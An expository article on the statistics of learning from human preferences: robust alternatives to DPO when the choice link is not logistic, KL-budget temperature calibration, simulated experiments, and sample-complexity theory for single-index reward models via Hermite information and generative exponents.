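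Under OSPO's guarantee, the error shrinks like √(log n/n) for simple classes of policies, almost as fast as for a linear index. For richer classes the rate is n^(−1/(2+p)), where p between 0 and 2 measures how quickly the number of distinguishable indices grows at finer resolution. These rates require a sufficiently accurate estimate of the link. With plain kernel regression, which Kallus uses in the experiments, the analysis leaves an extra term of about n^(−1/3), and this term dominates when p is below 1. Fitting local polynomials removes it if the link is smooth enough.

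OSPO also needs a sign check, because reversing the sign of every index mirrors the estimated link and leaves the likelihood unchanged. Training could therefore produce a policy that favours the worst responses. This can be corrected by computing the correlation between t and z after training and reversing the index if the correlation is negative.

Ranking SPO (RSPO) follows Han and does not estimate the link. It maximises the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a pair in which the person picked x₁ has a higher index than a pair in which the person picked x₂. If the link is symmetric, meaning Φ(−u) = 1 − Φ(u), we can list the chosen response first in every pair and write sᵢ for the resulting index of pair i. RSPO then counts the combinations of two pairs for which sᵢ + sⱼ > 0. This condition holds if the policy's ranking matches both choices, or if it contradicts only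 one and that pair's index is closer to zero than the other's.

The true index maximises the AUC and a reversed index has a low AUC, so RSPO needs no sign check. For simple classes, RSPO has the same √(log n/n) rate as OSPO. For complex classes, its bound can be much weaker. In one case that Kallus works out, OSPO's bound shrinks like n^(−1/4) and RSPO's like n^(−1/12), so halving the bound would take 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

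Gradient methods cannot maximise a count directly. The version of RSPO that Kallus trains replaces it with a logistic loss and has the name pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO):

DPO minimises Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)).

PoP-DPO minimises Σᵢⱼ log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ + sⱼ))).

A batch of B comparisons now gives B² terms, and the rest of a DPO training run can stay the same. However, PoP-DPO uses the logistic function again, and the AUC theorem does not cover it. Kallus suggests addressing this with a known bound, under which an excess logistic loss of ε gives an index error of order ε^(1/4).

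The bound is weakest when the link is not logistic, which is where it is needed most. It depends on the excess loss relative to the best of all possible indices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) derives, for preference data, that the best index under the logistic loss is the log odds of the choice. If the link is not logistic, the log odds are a curved function of the true index, and under the identification condition from the previous section, no policy in the class can have such an index. The excess loss then stays above zero however many comparisons there are, so the bound does not show that PoP-DPO converges to the right policy.

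All three guarantees describe a policy that fully optimises its objective. None shows that gradient descent on a neural network finds that policy.

### Meeting the KL budget

Since these methods learn the index only up to scale, a separate step has to set the temperature. Starting from a trained policy π, Kallus considers the family

π_β(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(1−1/β) π(x)^(1/β).

At β = 1 this is the trained policy, and as β grows it approaches the reference policy. Its KL divergence from the reference falls steadily, so a one-dimensional search finds the β at which the average divergence equals the budget κ. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses 50% and the trained policy gives them 80% and 20%, a divergence of 0.19. A budget of 0.1 requires β = 1.47, which gives 72% and 28%.

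The search needs prompts but no preference labels. With m held-out prompts, it adds an error of about √(log m/m) to the policy, so a modest validation set is usually enough. One can also calibrate in advance by searching only among policies that already meet the budget. The divergence estimate must then be accurate for every policy in the class at once, which takes more prompts when the class is rich.

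For a language model, the formula requires a sum over all possible responses. Kallus instead mixes the two models' next-token logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) with weights 1 − 1/β and 1/β. This approximation leaves out the total probability that the exact formula would give to each token's continuations. It works best when the trained policy is close to the reference.

### Two experiments with simulated choices

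Kallus tested the methods on choices simulated from known rewards, so that only the link varied. For a true reward gap u, the probability of choosing the first response was

½Λ(k(u − s)) + ½Λ(k(u + s)).

A shift of s = 0 gives a logistic link, under which doubling the reward gap always doubles the log odds. Larger shifts move the link away from this form. The synthetic experiment used k = 4 and the language-model experiment used k = 1, so the same shift violates the logistic assumption to very different degrees in the two experiments.

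| Link | Better response chosen, gap of 1 | Better response chosen, gap of 2 | Ratio of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, s = 0 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 2.0 |
| k = 4, s = 1.5 | 56.0% | 94.0% | 11.5 |
| k = 1, s = 0 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 2.0 |
| k = 1, s = 1.5 | 65.1% | 79.7% | 2.2 |

In the synthetic experiment, each prompt was a vector of 20 independent, normally distributed numbers, and the policy chose among 10 actions. The reference policy was uniform, and a random neural network with two hidden layers defined the true reward. Each method trained a network of the same architecture on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The score was the average true reward at a KL budget of 0.2, for shifts from 0 to 1.5.

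All the methods did well with a logistic link. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell. RSPO, in its PoP-DPO form, was robust to small shifts but also lost reward at larger ones, as expected from its logistic loss. OSPO had the highest reward at every shift, while PSPO's was lower but stayed roughly level. The prompts were normally distributed, but DPO's decline does not contradict Stein's lemma because the index was a nonlinear function of the prompt.

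The design favoured the new methods in that the policy class contained the best policy, as the theory requires. It may also have understated PSPO's performance, because PSPO had only four rounds of two training epochs each after a short warm start with DPO.

In the language-model experiment, the reference policy was Qwen3-0.6B, lightly fine-tuned on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples. It produced two responses of up to 128 tokens to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true reward and rescaled the gaps between paired scores to a standard deviation of 1 before simulating the choices. Each method then trained a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) without access to the scores.

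At a KL budget of 0.5, averaged over four replications, the methods again performed similarly under a logistic link. DPO lost more reward than the others as the shift grew. This time PoP-DPO was the most stable of the new methods, while PSPO and OSPO were noisier. At this scale, PSPO and OSPO need additional steps to estimate the link, including a rolling memory of past indices for OSPO and, for both methods, mixing in 5% of the logistic link to keep the gradients from vanishing.

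This second result is only indicative. Each main run made 25 optimiser updates on batches of 16 comparisons, so it took gradients on 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. At the start of training, when every index is zero, the PoP-DPO gradient is exactly twice the DPO gradient, and 25 updates leave little time for the methods to diverge. The evaluation used 64 prompts from the same pool as the training data. Because a reward model stood in for people, the experiment tests robustness to the link but doesn't show whether people prefer the resulting answers.

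### When plain DPO is good enough

If the link is close to logistic, there is little reason to replace DPO. Developers can check this roughly by sorting held-out comparisons by the trained policy's index, grouping them, and comparing the proportion of x₁ choices in each group with a logistic curve, allowing the curve a different slope. A clear mismatch is a warning, but a good match is weaker evidence, particularly when each prompt has only two responses, because a flexible policy can then fit the log odds of each pair separately. The curve will then look logistic even if the reward gaps are wrong.

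A wrong link also matters little for a linear reward on frozen features, provided that the feature differences satisfy the linearity condition and the developer sets the temperature by a KL budget. To check the condition, one can plot other projections of D against the fitted index and look for curvature. If the plots curve, Chang and colleagues point to an older remedy of weighting the observations to make their distribution resemble a normal distribution. This requires a density estimate, which is hard to obtain in thousands of dimensions.

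Some problems remain even with an estimated link. PSPO, OSPO and RSPO all rely on a common link, which does not exist if the noise varies from prompt to prompt. DPO can still be useful then. Kallus notes that it is maximum score estimation with a logistic loss in place of the count of correct predictions, so it pushes the policy towards the right order within each pair even if the sizes of the gaps are wrong. The policy class can also be too small. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a result that a restricted class may be unable to represent the reward behind the choices, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

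When the check reveals a mismatch, PoP-DPO is the easiest alternative to try on a language model, though the synthetic results suggest that it works only for moderate departures from a logistic link. OSPO has better theory and did better in the synthetic experiment, but it is harder to train at scale. Kallus also proposes a compromise that trains an initial policy, estimates the link once from its indices, then trains again with that link fixed. The final stage would be as simple as DPO, but the method lacks a convergence proof, partly because the initial policy must converge fast enough and PSPO has no known convergence rate.

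## How many examples a neural network needs to find the direction

Kallus's guarantees leave open whether gradient descent on a neural network can find the best policy, and how much data it would need. Theorists have studied these questions most thoroughly for numerical scores, the setting of Higuchi and colleagues. Each training example in that setting pairs an input x, which has d independent standard normal coordinates, with a score y equal to σ*(θ*·x) plus noise. The number of examples needed to find θ* ranges from about d to a high power of d, depending on the shape of the reward link σ* and the training algorithm.

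### A random start is almost perpendicular

A two-layer network projects the input onto many weight vectors and passes each projection through a fixed nonlinear function (the activation). Its last layer, the readout, takes a weighted sum of the results. In this theory, each weight vector w has length one and starts in a random direction. Training has found the feature direction when some of the weight vectors point along θ*. The overlap m = w·θ*, the cosine of the angle between w and θ*, measures how closely they are aligned.

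If we choose coordinates so that θ* is the first axis, m is the first coordinate of w. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, and the typical size of the overlap is about 1/√d. For d = 1,000 that is 0.03, an angle of 88 degrees. Drawing more random directions does not help, because the chance that a given direction has an overlap above 0.5 is about 1 in 10⁶⁴.

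Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, divide training into a search phase and a descent phase. Search ends with weak recovery, when the overlap exceeds a positive number that does not shrink as d grows. Later papers also accept a threshold that shrinks logarithmically. Descent ends with strong recovery, when the overlap is above 1 − ε for a small ε. They proved that descent takes order d examples whatever the reward link. Search takes far more examples for all but the simplest links.

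### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

The length of the search depends on how the reward link breaks down into Hermite polynomials. After the constant He₀(u) = 1, the first four are

He₁(u) = u

He₂(u) = u² − 1

He₃(u) = u³ − 3u

He₄(u) = u⁴ − 6u² + 3.

If u is standard normal, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages zero, and the square of Heⱼ averages j!. Any reward link with finite variance is therefore a sum

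σ*(u) = Σⱼ (cⱼ/j!) Heⱼ(u), where cⱼ = E[σ*(u) Heⱼ(u)].

The number cⱼ is the degree-j Hermite coefficient. Some papers divide it by √(j!), which changes its size but not whether it is zero.

These polynomials are useful here because of what happens with two different projections. The neuron's projection w·x and the true projection θ*·x are both standard normal, and their correlation is m. The average of Heᵢ(w·x) Heⱼ(θ*·x) is j! mʲ when i = j and zero otherwise. If the activation σ has Hermite coefficients bⱼ, the average product of the score and the neuron's output is therefore

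E[y σ(w·x)] = Σⱼ (bⱼcⱼ/j!) mʲ.

When the readout weights are small, gradient descent on the squared error moves w to increase this quantity, or to decrease it if the neuron's readout weight is negative. Since m starts near zero, the lowest power of m with a nonzero coefficient dominates. The information exponent p is the smallest degree j ≥ 1 for which cⱼ is not zero. The constant term is excluded because it is the same for every w.

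The link 2u − u² from the earlier examples has c₁ = 2, so its information exponent p is 1. Linear regression of y on x converges to c₁θ*, so it finds the direction if and only if p = 1. It fails for u², which has exponent 2. A small change to a link can change its exponent substantially. For example, u³ equals He₃(u) + 3He₁(u) and has exponent 1, but subtracting 3u leaves He₃(u), which has exponent 3.

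### How the overlap grows

In online gradient descent, each step uses one new example and then discards it, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. Differentiating mᵖ gives a multiple of mᵖ⁻¹, and Ben Arous and colleagues approximate the average effect of a step as

mₜ₊₁ ≈ mₜ + (δ/d) C mₜᵖ⁻¹,

where δ is the step size and C is a positive constant. With p = 4 and d = 1,000, the factor m³ is about 0.00003 at a random start. At an overlap of 0.5 it is 0.125, about 4,000 times larger, so nearly all the time goes into the early steps.

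If p = 1, the growth does not depend on m, and the overlap reaches a fixed size after order d steps. If p = 2, growth is exponential and takes order d log d steps at a fixed step size. For p ≥ 3 we can treat the recursion as the differential equation dm/dt = (δC/d)mᵖ⁻¹. Solving it from a start of 1/√d gives a search time T of about

d^(p/2) / (δC(p − 2)).

A larger step size shortens the search, but each example also pushes w in a random direction. After T steps, these pushes add up to about δ√T/d along θ*. This stays below the initial overlap of 1/√d only if δ is at most about √(d/T). Substituting this value into the search time gives T of order d^(p−1). Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, for p ≥ 3, this many examples are enough up to logarithmic factors, and that with far fewer the overlap stays near zero.

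In their simulations with d = 3,000 and the link u³ − 3u, the search took up most of a run of 90 million examples when training began from a random start. When training began at an overlap of 0.5, it converged quickly within a run of 1.5 million examples, much as it did for u².

All this assumes that C is positive, which requires the activation to have a nonzero coefficient of the right sign at degree p. Since nobody knows the reward link in advance, theorists randomise the activations or the signs of the readout weights so that some neurons meet this condition. A mismatch at higher degrees can also stop training before it reaches θ*. In one of Ben Arous and colleagues' examples, the loss varies with the overlap m as −m² + m⁴, which is lowest at m = 0.71. Gradient descent then achieves weak recovery but stays 45 degrees away from θ*.

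### Transforming the scores

A learner can replace each score y with a function T(y) before training. The data then follow a single-index model with the same direction but a different link, which may have a lower information exponent. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k as the smallest information exponent achievable by any transformation for which T(y) has finite variance. Since T can leave the scores unchanged, k is never larger than p.

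Equivalently, the exponent k is the smallest degree j for which the average of Heⱼ(u), among inputs with a given score, depends on that score. If k = 1, the average projection onto θ* varies with the score. If k = 2, the average projection is zero at every score, but the spread of the projections varies with the score.

For polynomial links the generative exponent k is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if the polynomial is even, meaning that σ*(−u) = σ*(u). The link u³ − 3u is not even, so it has k = 1. Cubing its values gives a function whose degree-1 coefficient is 324, so linear regression on the cubed scores would find the direction.

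### A worked example

Consider the reward link

σ*(u) = −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3).

The link function σ*(u) = −He₄(u) equals −3 at u = 0, rises to its maximum of 6 at u = ±√3, and then falls without limit as |u| grows. It fits the assumptions of Higuchi and colleagues, who study polynomial links that are bounded above. Its only nonzero Hermite coefficient is c₄ = −24, so its information exponent is 4.

Squaring it gives u⁸ − 12u⁶ + 42u⁴ − 36u² + 9. To find the degree-2 coefficient, multiply by u² − 1 and average. For a standard normal u, the average of u²ⁱ(u² − 1) is 2i times the average of u²ⁱ, and u², u⁴, u⁶ and u⁸ average 1, 3, 15 and 105. The coefficient is therefore

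8 × 105 − 12 × 6 × 15 + 42 × 4 × 3 − 36 × 2 × 1 = 840 − 1,080 + 504 − 72 = 192.

The squared link has information exponent 2. No transformation can lower it to 1, because any function of an even link is also even and has no degree-1 coefficient, so the generative exponent is also 2. Noise in the scores does not affect this calculation if it has mean zero and is independent of the input, since on average it adds only a constant to the squared score.

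The matrix y²(xxᵀ − I) has average 192 θ*θ*ᵀ, so the leading eigenvector of this average is the feature direction. Equivalently, inputs weighted by their squared noise-free scores have variance 9 along θ* and 1 in every perpendicular direction. If y² is replaced with y, the average is the zero matrix.

For d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, online gradient descent on the raw scores needs d³ = 1 billion examples, while a method that uses the squared scores needs d, or 1,000. The real gap is probably smaller, because a few extreme inputs dominate the average squared score. For example, at u = 4 the score is −163 and its square is 26,569, while the average squared score is 24.

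A threshold avoids such extremes. Without noise, scores below −3 occur only when |u| is above √6. Inputs with these scores make up 1.4% of the total, and their variance along θ* is 7.8. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that earlier algorithms for polynomial links relied on such thresholds.

Data cannot determine the sign of θ* here, because θ* and −θ* give every input the same reward. Gradient descent moves weight vectors that start with a positive overlap towards θ* and those that start with a negative overlap towards −θ*. Either direction gives the right reward once the network has fitted the link. When p is odd and at least 3, the starting sign matters, because a vector whose initial overlap has the wrong sign moves towards zero overlap and stalls.

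### Using the same example twice

Ordinary training does not square or threshold the scores, but it can produce a similar effect when it uses an example more than once. Take one neuron with activation σ and a gradient step of size η on the example (x, y). The step adds ηyσ′(w·x)x to w. The neuron's projection of the same input therefore changes by η|x|²yσ′(w·x), and |x|² is close to d. A second step on this example multiplies y by the slope of the activation at the shifted projection, which is approximately

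y σ′(w·x) + ηd y² σ′(w·x) σ″(w·x) + terms in y³ and higher.

The second step therefore contains the squared score, although the loss function has not changed.

Lee and colleagues proved that for every polynomial link, raising the score to some power lowers the information exponent to 1 or 2. A two-layer network that takes two steps on each batch can use this to learn the reward from order d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree. For links with a generative exponent k of 3 or more, their algorithm needs about d^(k−1) examples.

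Reuse is not enough if the steps are too small. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, showed how the sample count depends on the learning rate. One of their algorithms updates the readout with learning rate η and then uses the same example to update the weight vectors, which brings in y² but no higher powers. Under suitable conditions on the activation, it needs about the smaller of d^(p−1) and d^(q−1)/η² examples, where q is the information exponent of the squared link. (If q is 1, the second expression is d/η².)

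For the quartic link above, p is 4 and q is 2, so the count is the smaller of d³ and d/η². With d = 1,000, this gives 1,000 examples at η = 1, 100,000 at η = 0.1 and 10 million at η = 0.01. At η = 0.001 or below, the squared term no longer helps and the count is a billion. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best known bounds for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow uses the whole dataset at every moment. The squared term's failure to help at small η may explain this.

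Higuchi and colleagues obtain powers of the score in another way, by giving each example a weight that is exponential in its score.

### What efficient algorithms can achieve

With unlimited computing time, on the order of d examples are enough for any of these links. One could test a fine grid of directions and keep the one that fits best, but the grid would need exponentially many points. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and their colleagues studied how many examples an efficient algorithm needs and derived a lower bound of order d^(k/2) for two broad classes of method.

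A statistical-query algorithm receives only averages of chosen functions of x and y over the data distribution, each with an error of about 1/√n, the sampling error from n examples. Low-degree methods test for a hidden direction by computing a polynomial of modest degree in the data. The bounds for both come from the same calculation. Two random candidate directions have an overlap of about 1/√d, and the leading term in the comparison of their data distributions is proportional to the k-th power of the overlap, or d^(−k/2). An algorithm therefore needs roughly d^(k/2) examples before the signal stands out from sampling noise.

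Damian and colleagues also gave an algorithm that matches the bound. It transforms the scores, averages a tensor built from Hermite polynomials of the inputs, and contracts that tensor to a vector or matrix, which it uses to compute the direction. It needs order d^(k/2) examples, or order d if k is 1 or 2. Reaching an overlap of 0.99, an angle of 8 degrees, adds about 50d examples, again ignoring constants. Lee and colleagues' guarantee for gradient descent is weaker here, requiring about 10,000d examples for the same accuracy.

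The table gives these results for several links, omitting constants and logarithms. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists many of the same information exponents.

| Reward link | Information exponent p | Generative exponent k | Online gradient descent | Best efficient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u − u² | 1 | 1 | d | d |
| u² | 2 | 2 | d | d |
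| u³ − 3u | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| u² exp(−u²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |

The lower bound does not cover every efficient algorithm. Extending it beyond low-degree methods to all efficient ones relies on an unproved conjecture, and lattice-based algorithms beat the statistical-query bound for some links when the scores contain no noise. Human ratings are noisy, so this exception probably matters little for reward models.

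A generative exponent above 2 is also rare. For the link u² exp(−au²), the degree-2 coefficient is proportional to 3v² − v, where v = 1/(1 + 2a). This is zero at a = 1, which gives the last row of the table. At any other positive a, including 1.1, it is nonzero and the exponent drops to 2. When a is close to 1, however, the coefficient is small, so the constant in front of d is large. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes links with exponents above 2 as extremely fine-tuned. It also shows that for some links with exponent 2, heavy noise opens a large gap between the number of examples that contain enough information and the number that efficient methods need.

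Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* that a two-layer network can reach the d^(k/2) bound, up to logarithmic factors, for every generative exponent k above 2. Their algorithm makes many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron and averages their gradients. Because the copies point in nearly perpendicular directions, averaging cancels much of the noise but keeps the signal along θ*. In simulations with the link u² exp(−u²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the theorem predicts.

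The algorithm differs considerably from ordinary training. It requires knowing the generative exponent in advance, and for general links Chen and colleagues design the activation and loss for that exponent. With k = 4 and d = 1,000, the theorem requires about 30 million copies of each neuron, ignoring constants and logarithms. When only s coordinates of θ* are nonzero and s is well below √d, a variant of the algorithm needs about sᵏ examples. For the quartic link, where k = 2, having 10 nonzero coordinates out of 1,000 reduces the count from about 1,000 to about 100.

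### What learning the direction saves

Once a network has found θ*, it only has to learn a function of one variable. The quartic link has five coefficients, regardless of d. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the number of examples needed to fit the readout at this stage depends on the desired accuracy and only logarithmically on d.

A method with fixed features cannot reduce the number of examples in this way. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves that with fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, a kernel method that treats all directions in input space alike can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. For the quartic link, it would need on the order of d⁴ examples, or 10¹² for d = 1,000. With substantially fewer, it would do no better than predicting the average score, because the link has no lower-degree part to learn. A general polynomial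 in 1,000 variables has about 42 billion fourth-degree terms, and the kernel method cannot exploit the fact that in this case they all come from a single direction.

The result also applies to neural networks that are very wide and whose weights barely move during training, because they behave like kernel methods with fixed features. In simulations by Ghorbani and colleagues with up to 100 dimensions, networks with random, frozen first-layer weights could not beat a constant prediction on a simple quadratic function. A neural network therefore has the advantage only if training moves its weight vectors.

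Frozen features may still suit some reward models. The theorem concerns kernels with no preferred direction in the raw input, whereas a pre-trained language model's features already reflect a lot of structure in text. If the reward is linear in those features, logistic regression on them may need only order d comparisons.

### More directions, other inputs and deeper networks

A real reward may depend on several projections, perhaps one for accuracy and another for tone. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extended the generative exponent to this case in *The Generative Leap*. Their algorithm finds the directions in stages, using the projections already found as extra labels for the next stage. The number of examples needed depends on the highest exponent of any stage, k, and again scales as d^(k/2), or as d if k is at most 2. They also proved a matching lower bound for low-degree methods.

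Polynomials of several projections have an exponent of at most 2, and so do rewards that a ReLU network of any fixed depth computes from a fixed number of projections. The sign of a product of r projections is much harder to learn, with an exponent of r. It takes about 32,000 examples when r = 3 and d = 1,000. These counts leave out a constant that depends on the reward function, and Damian, Lee and Bruna conjecture that in some cases this constant grows exponentially with the number of directions. The theory covers the two-index model that pairwise comparisons produce under a curved reward link if the inputs are normally distributed.

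Most of these results require independent standard normal coordinates, which a language model's hidden states do not have. Tsiolis and colleagues cite work on other spherically symmetric inputs, and on normal inputs whose variance is larger in some directions. Most of the theorems about training also concern two-layer networks whose layers are trained separately. Tsiolis and colleagues extend their own algorithm to deeper, sparsely connected networks, where each extra layer adds a higher power of the score, but they say the conditions for this are generally difficult to verify. Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply the theory to questions about language models. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses both exponents to analyse how a strong model learns from a weaker one.

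The random start may be the least realistic assumption for reward models. Developers begin with a pre-trained language model, and some of its internal directions may already overlap substantially with θ*. Ben Arous and colleagues' results imply that from a fixed positive overlap, order d examples are enough, whatever the information exponent. If pre-training provides such a start, the quartic case requires far fewer than a billion examples.

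## Weighting examples by reward, with scores and with comparisons

Pre-training may make a reward model's feature direction easier to learn, but Higuchi and colleagues analyse the harder case of a random start. They train the first layer of a network on numerical scores and weight each example by the exponential of its score. This weighting has the same effect as a nonlinear transformation of the scores, so the network can find the feature direction from about d examples. The argument does not apply to comparisons, because transforming a yes-or-no label achieves nothing, although comparisons can still reveal the direction for a different reason.

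### The weighted update

Higuchi and colleagues use the scores described in the previous section, y = σ*(θ*·x) + ζ, where the noise ζ is uniform between −τ and τ. Their reward link is a polynomial with a finite maximum, so rewards are bounded above.

The reason for weighting is that the final policy will favour high-reward inputs, so errors there matter most. Ideally, the loss would weight each input by the exponential of its true reward over a temperature. The true reward is unknown, so the score takes its place:

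loss = average of exp(y/β1) (y − f(x))²,

where f(x) is the network's output and β1 is the feature-learning temperature. The final policy has its own temperature, β2, which can be lower.

During this stage the readout stays frozen at small random values, and only the first-layer weight vectors move. The gradient of the loss for one neuron contains the factor exp(y/β1)(y − f(x)). Since the readout is small, f(x) is small too, and Higuchi and colleagues keep only the leading part, y exp(y/β1). Each new example then changes the neuron's weight vector w in two steps:

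1. Add η a y exp(y/β1) σ′(w·x) x⊥ to w, where η is the step size, a is the neuron's readout weight, σ is the activation and x⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to w.
2. Rescale w to length one.

Without weights, the same update would contain y instead of y exp(y/β1), so weighting amounts to training on transformed scores. At β1 = 10, for example, scores of −30, 0 and 6 become −1.5, 0 and 10.9.

The theorems below describe this simplified update, not the full gradient. The simplification is common in this field, and Tsiolis and colleagues make it for unweighted training. Higuchi and colleagues do not bound the effect of the term they drop, exp(y/β1) f(x), which matters more as the network starts to fit the scores.

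### Why the weight reveals the direction

Expanding the exponential shows which powers of the score the update contains:

y exp(y/β1) = y + y²/β1 + y³/(2β1²) + y⁴/(6β1³) + …

The previous section showed that a power of the score can have a lower information exponent than the score itself. Let Uᵢ(β1) be the average of y exp(y/β1) Heᵢ(θ*·x), which is the degree-i signal available to the first layer. Let k be the generative exponent of the reward link, and let I be the smallest power for which σ*ᴵ has information exponent k. Higuchi and colleagues make two claims about this signal in Lemma 4.2.

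First, Uᵢ(β1) is zero for every degree i from 1 to k − 1, at any temperature. After averaging over the noise, the weighted score is a function of σ*(θ*·x), and by the definition of the generative exponent, every such function has a zero coefficient at those degrees.

Second, at high temperatures the degree-k signal is approximately

U_k(β1) ≈ (degree-k coefficient of σ*ᴵ) / ((I − 1)! β1^(I−1)).

This follows from the terms of the expansion. The powers y, y², …, y^(I−1) contribute nothing at degree k, because I is the first power that does. The next term is yᴵ/((I − 1)! β1^(I−1)). Averaging yᴵ over the noise gives σ*ᴵ plus lower powers of σ*, which also contribute nothing. All later terms together are of order 1/β1ᴵ.

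The last step requires the reward to be bounded above. No score then exceeds the maximum reward plus τ, so the weight exp(y/β1) is bounded and the remainder has a finite average. For a link with no maximum, such as u³ − 3u, the average weight would be infinite at every temperature.

For the quartic link −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3), k = I = 2. The squared link has a degree-2 coefficient of 192, so the signal is about 192/β1.

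Theorem 4.3 turns the signal into a number of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it gives

weak recovery: β1^(2(I−1)) d^max(k−1, 1) examples,

strong recovery, to an overlap of 1 − ε: a further β1^(2(I−1)) d/ε² examples.

The temperature changes the strength of the signal, and the number of steps needed scales with the inverse square of that strength. If the signal is half as strong, the steps must be half as large to keep the random pushes under control, so each step makes a quarter of the progress.

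Polynomial links have a generative exponent of 1 or 2, so weak recovery takes about β1^(2(I−1)) d examples for every link the theorem covers. For the quartic link this is β1²d. At d = 1,000 and β1 = 10, that is 100,000 examples, compared with a billion for unweighted online training. At β1 = 1,000 it is also a billion, so weighting no longer has an advantage. For 2u − u², where the raw score already has the lowest possible exponent, I is 1 and the formula gives about d examples regardless of temperature.

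The strong-recovery bound is much larger when the target accuracy is high. For an overlap of 0.99, ε = 0.01 and the second count is 10,000 times the first. In the unweighted theory for this link, by contrast, the initial search used most of the examples.

The theorem guarantees only that a constant fraction of the neurons recover θ*, because only about half of the random readout weights have the right sign. The activation must also have a nonzero Hermite coefficient at degree k. If the activation were the quartic link itself, for example, its degree-2 coefficient would be zero and the theorem would not apply, even though the neurons would have exactly the right shape.

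### Choosing the feature-learning temperature

Lemma 4.2 guarantees a signal of at least a constant times 1/β1^(I−1) once β1 is above some threshold. Higuchi and colleagues explain that the threshold is needed because, early in training, a very low β1 gives nearly all the weight to a few high-scoring examples, and the network may overfit to them before it has found the direction. If β1 is very high, all the weights are close to 1 and the useful signal disappears.

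Numerical integration for the quartic link, with τ = 1, shows both effects. The effective share of examples is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. It is 100% when all weights are equal and falls as the weight concentrates on a few examples. The last column is the average squared value of y exp(y/β1), divided by the square of the degree-2 signal. This ratio is a rough guide to how the number of examples needed depends on the temperature.

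| β1 | Effective share of examples | Relative number of examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013% | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 12% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.7 |
| 100 | over 99% | 10 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 670 |

Temperatures between 1 and 10 work well here, and a temperature ten times too high or too low is still tolerable. At low temperatures, much of the damage comes from noise. When β1 is well below τ, the weighting favours examples whose noise happened to be high, and this alone multiplies the effective share by about β1/τ.

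The table also shows that the approximation 192/β1 is inaccurate at small β1. At β1 = 1,000 it gives 0.192 and the exact signal is 0.179, but at β1 = 10 it gives 19.2 and the exact signal is 3.3. The next term in the expansion, −13,824/β1², equals the first in magnitude at β1 = 72. The growth with β1² is therefore a good description only at temperatures of several hundred or more, far above the best choice for this link.

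The theorem requires β1 to be above a constant threshold that depends on the link but not on d, and it does not give the threshold's value. It also does not show that lower temperatures fail. In the quartic example, lower temperatures still give a signal but require more examples.

Earlier work needed a temperature that grew with the dimension. In *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning*, Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that predict a single-index function's value at a new input from examples in the prompt. Softmax attention weights each example by an exponential, so when the score y is part of the input, the layer's output contains averages of y exp(y/ρ), where ρ is the temperature. They proved that a clipped version of this transformed score has an information exponent equal to the generative exponent. They also trained a six-layer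 GPT-2 model on the link u³ − 3u. The number of prompt examples it needed grew roughly as d^1.13 to d^1.16, whereas methods that use only correlations with the raw score need at least d^1.5.

According to Higuchi and colleagues, the clipping argument requires a temperature that grows as a power of log d, and their constant threshold removes this fundamental limitation. The gain is modest. For example, a temperature of (log d)² would rise from 48 at d = 1,000 to 191 at d = 1,000,000, so the factor β1² for the quartic link would grow 16-fold while d grew 1,000-fold. Both analyses ignore logarithmic factors in their final counts, so their stated rates are the same. The constant threshold also comes with a narrower class of links. Higuchi and colleagues avoid the need for clipping by excluding links such as u³ − 3u, which Nishikawa and colleagues can handle by clipping extreme values.

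### A comparison is not a score

Everything so far depends on scores that can take many values. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, where the label z is 1 if a person picks x₁ and 0 if they pick x₂. Any function T of such a label is a straight line:

T(z) = T(0) + (T(1) − T(0)) z.

When the label z is 0 or 1, z exp(z/β1) equals z exp(1/β1), so weighting by the label multiplies the signal by a constant and leaves its Hermite degrees unchanged. Using an example twice doesn't change them either, because z² = z. With labels of +1 and −1, using an example twice still doesn't help, because z² is always 1 and contains no information.

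*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) explains that the information exponent describes algorithms that use labels only through averages of y times a function of x. A 0/1 label z cannot be used in any other way, because any function of z and the inputs equals a function of the inputs alone plus z times another function of the inputs.

Learning from comparisons avoids the quartic link's information exponent of 4, because the person's choice has already transformed the reward. The probability of choosing x₁ is a curved function of the reward gap, and the curvature can supply the missing signal. This calculation appears not to have been published as a theorem for comparisons, but it is short.

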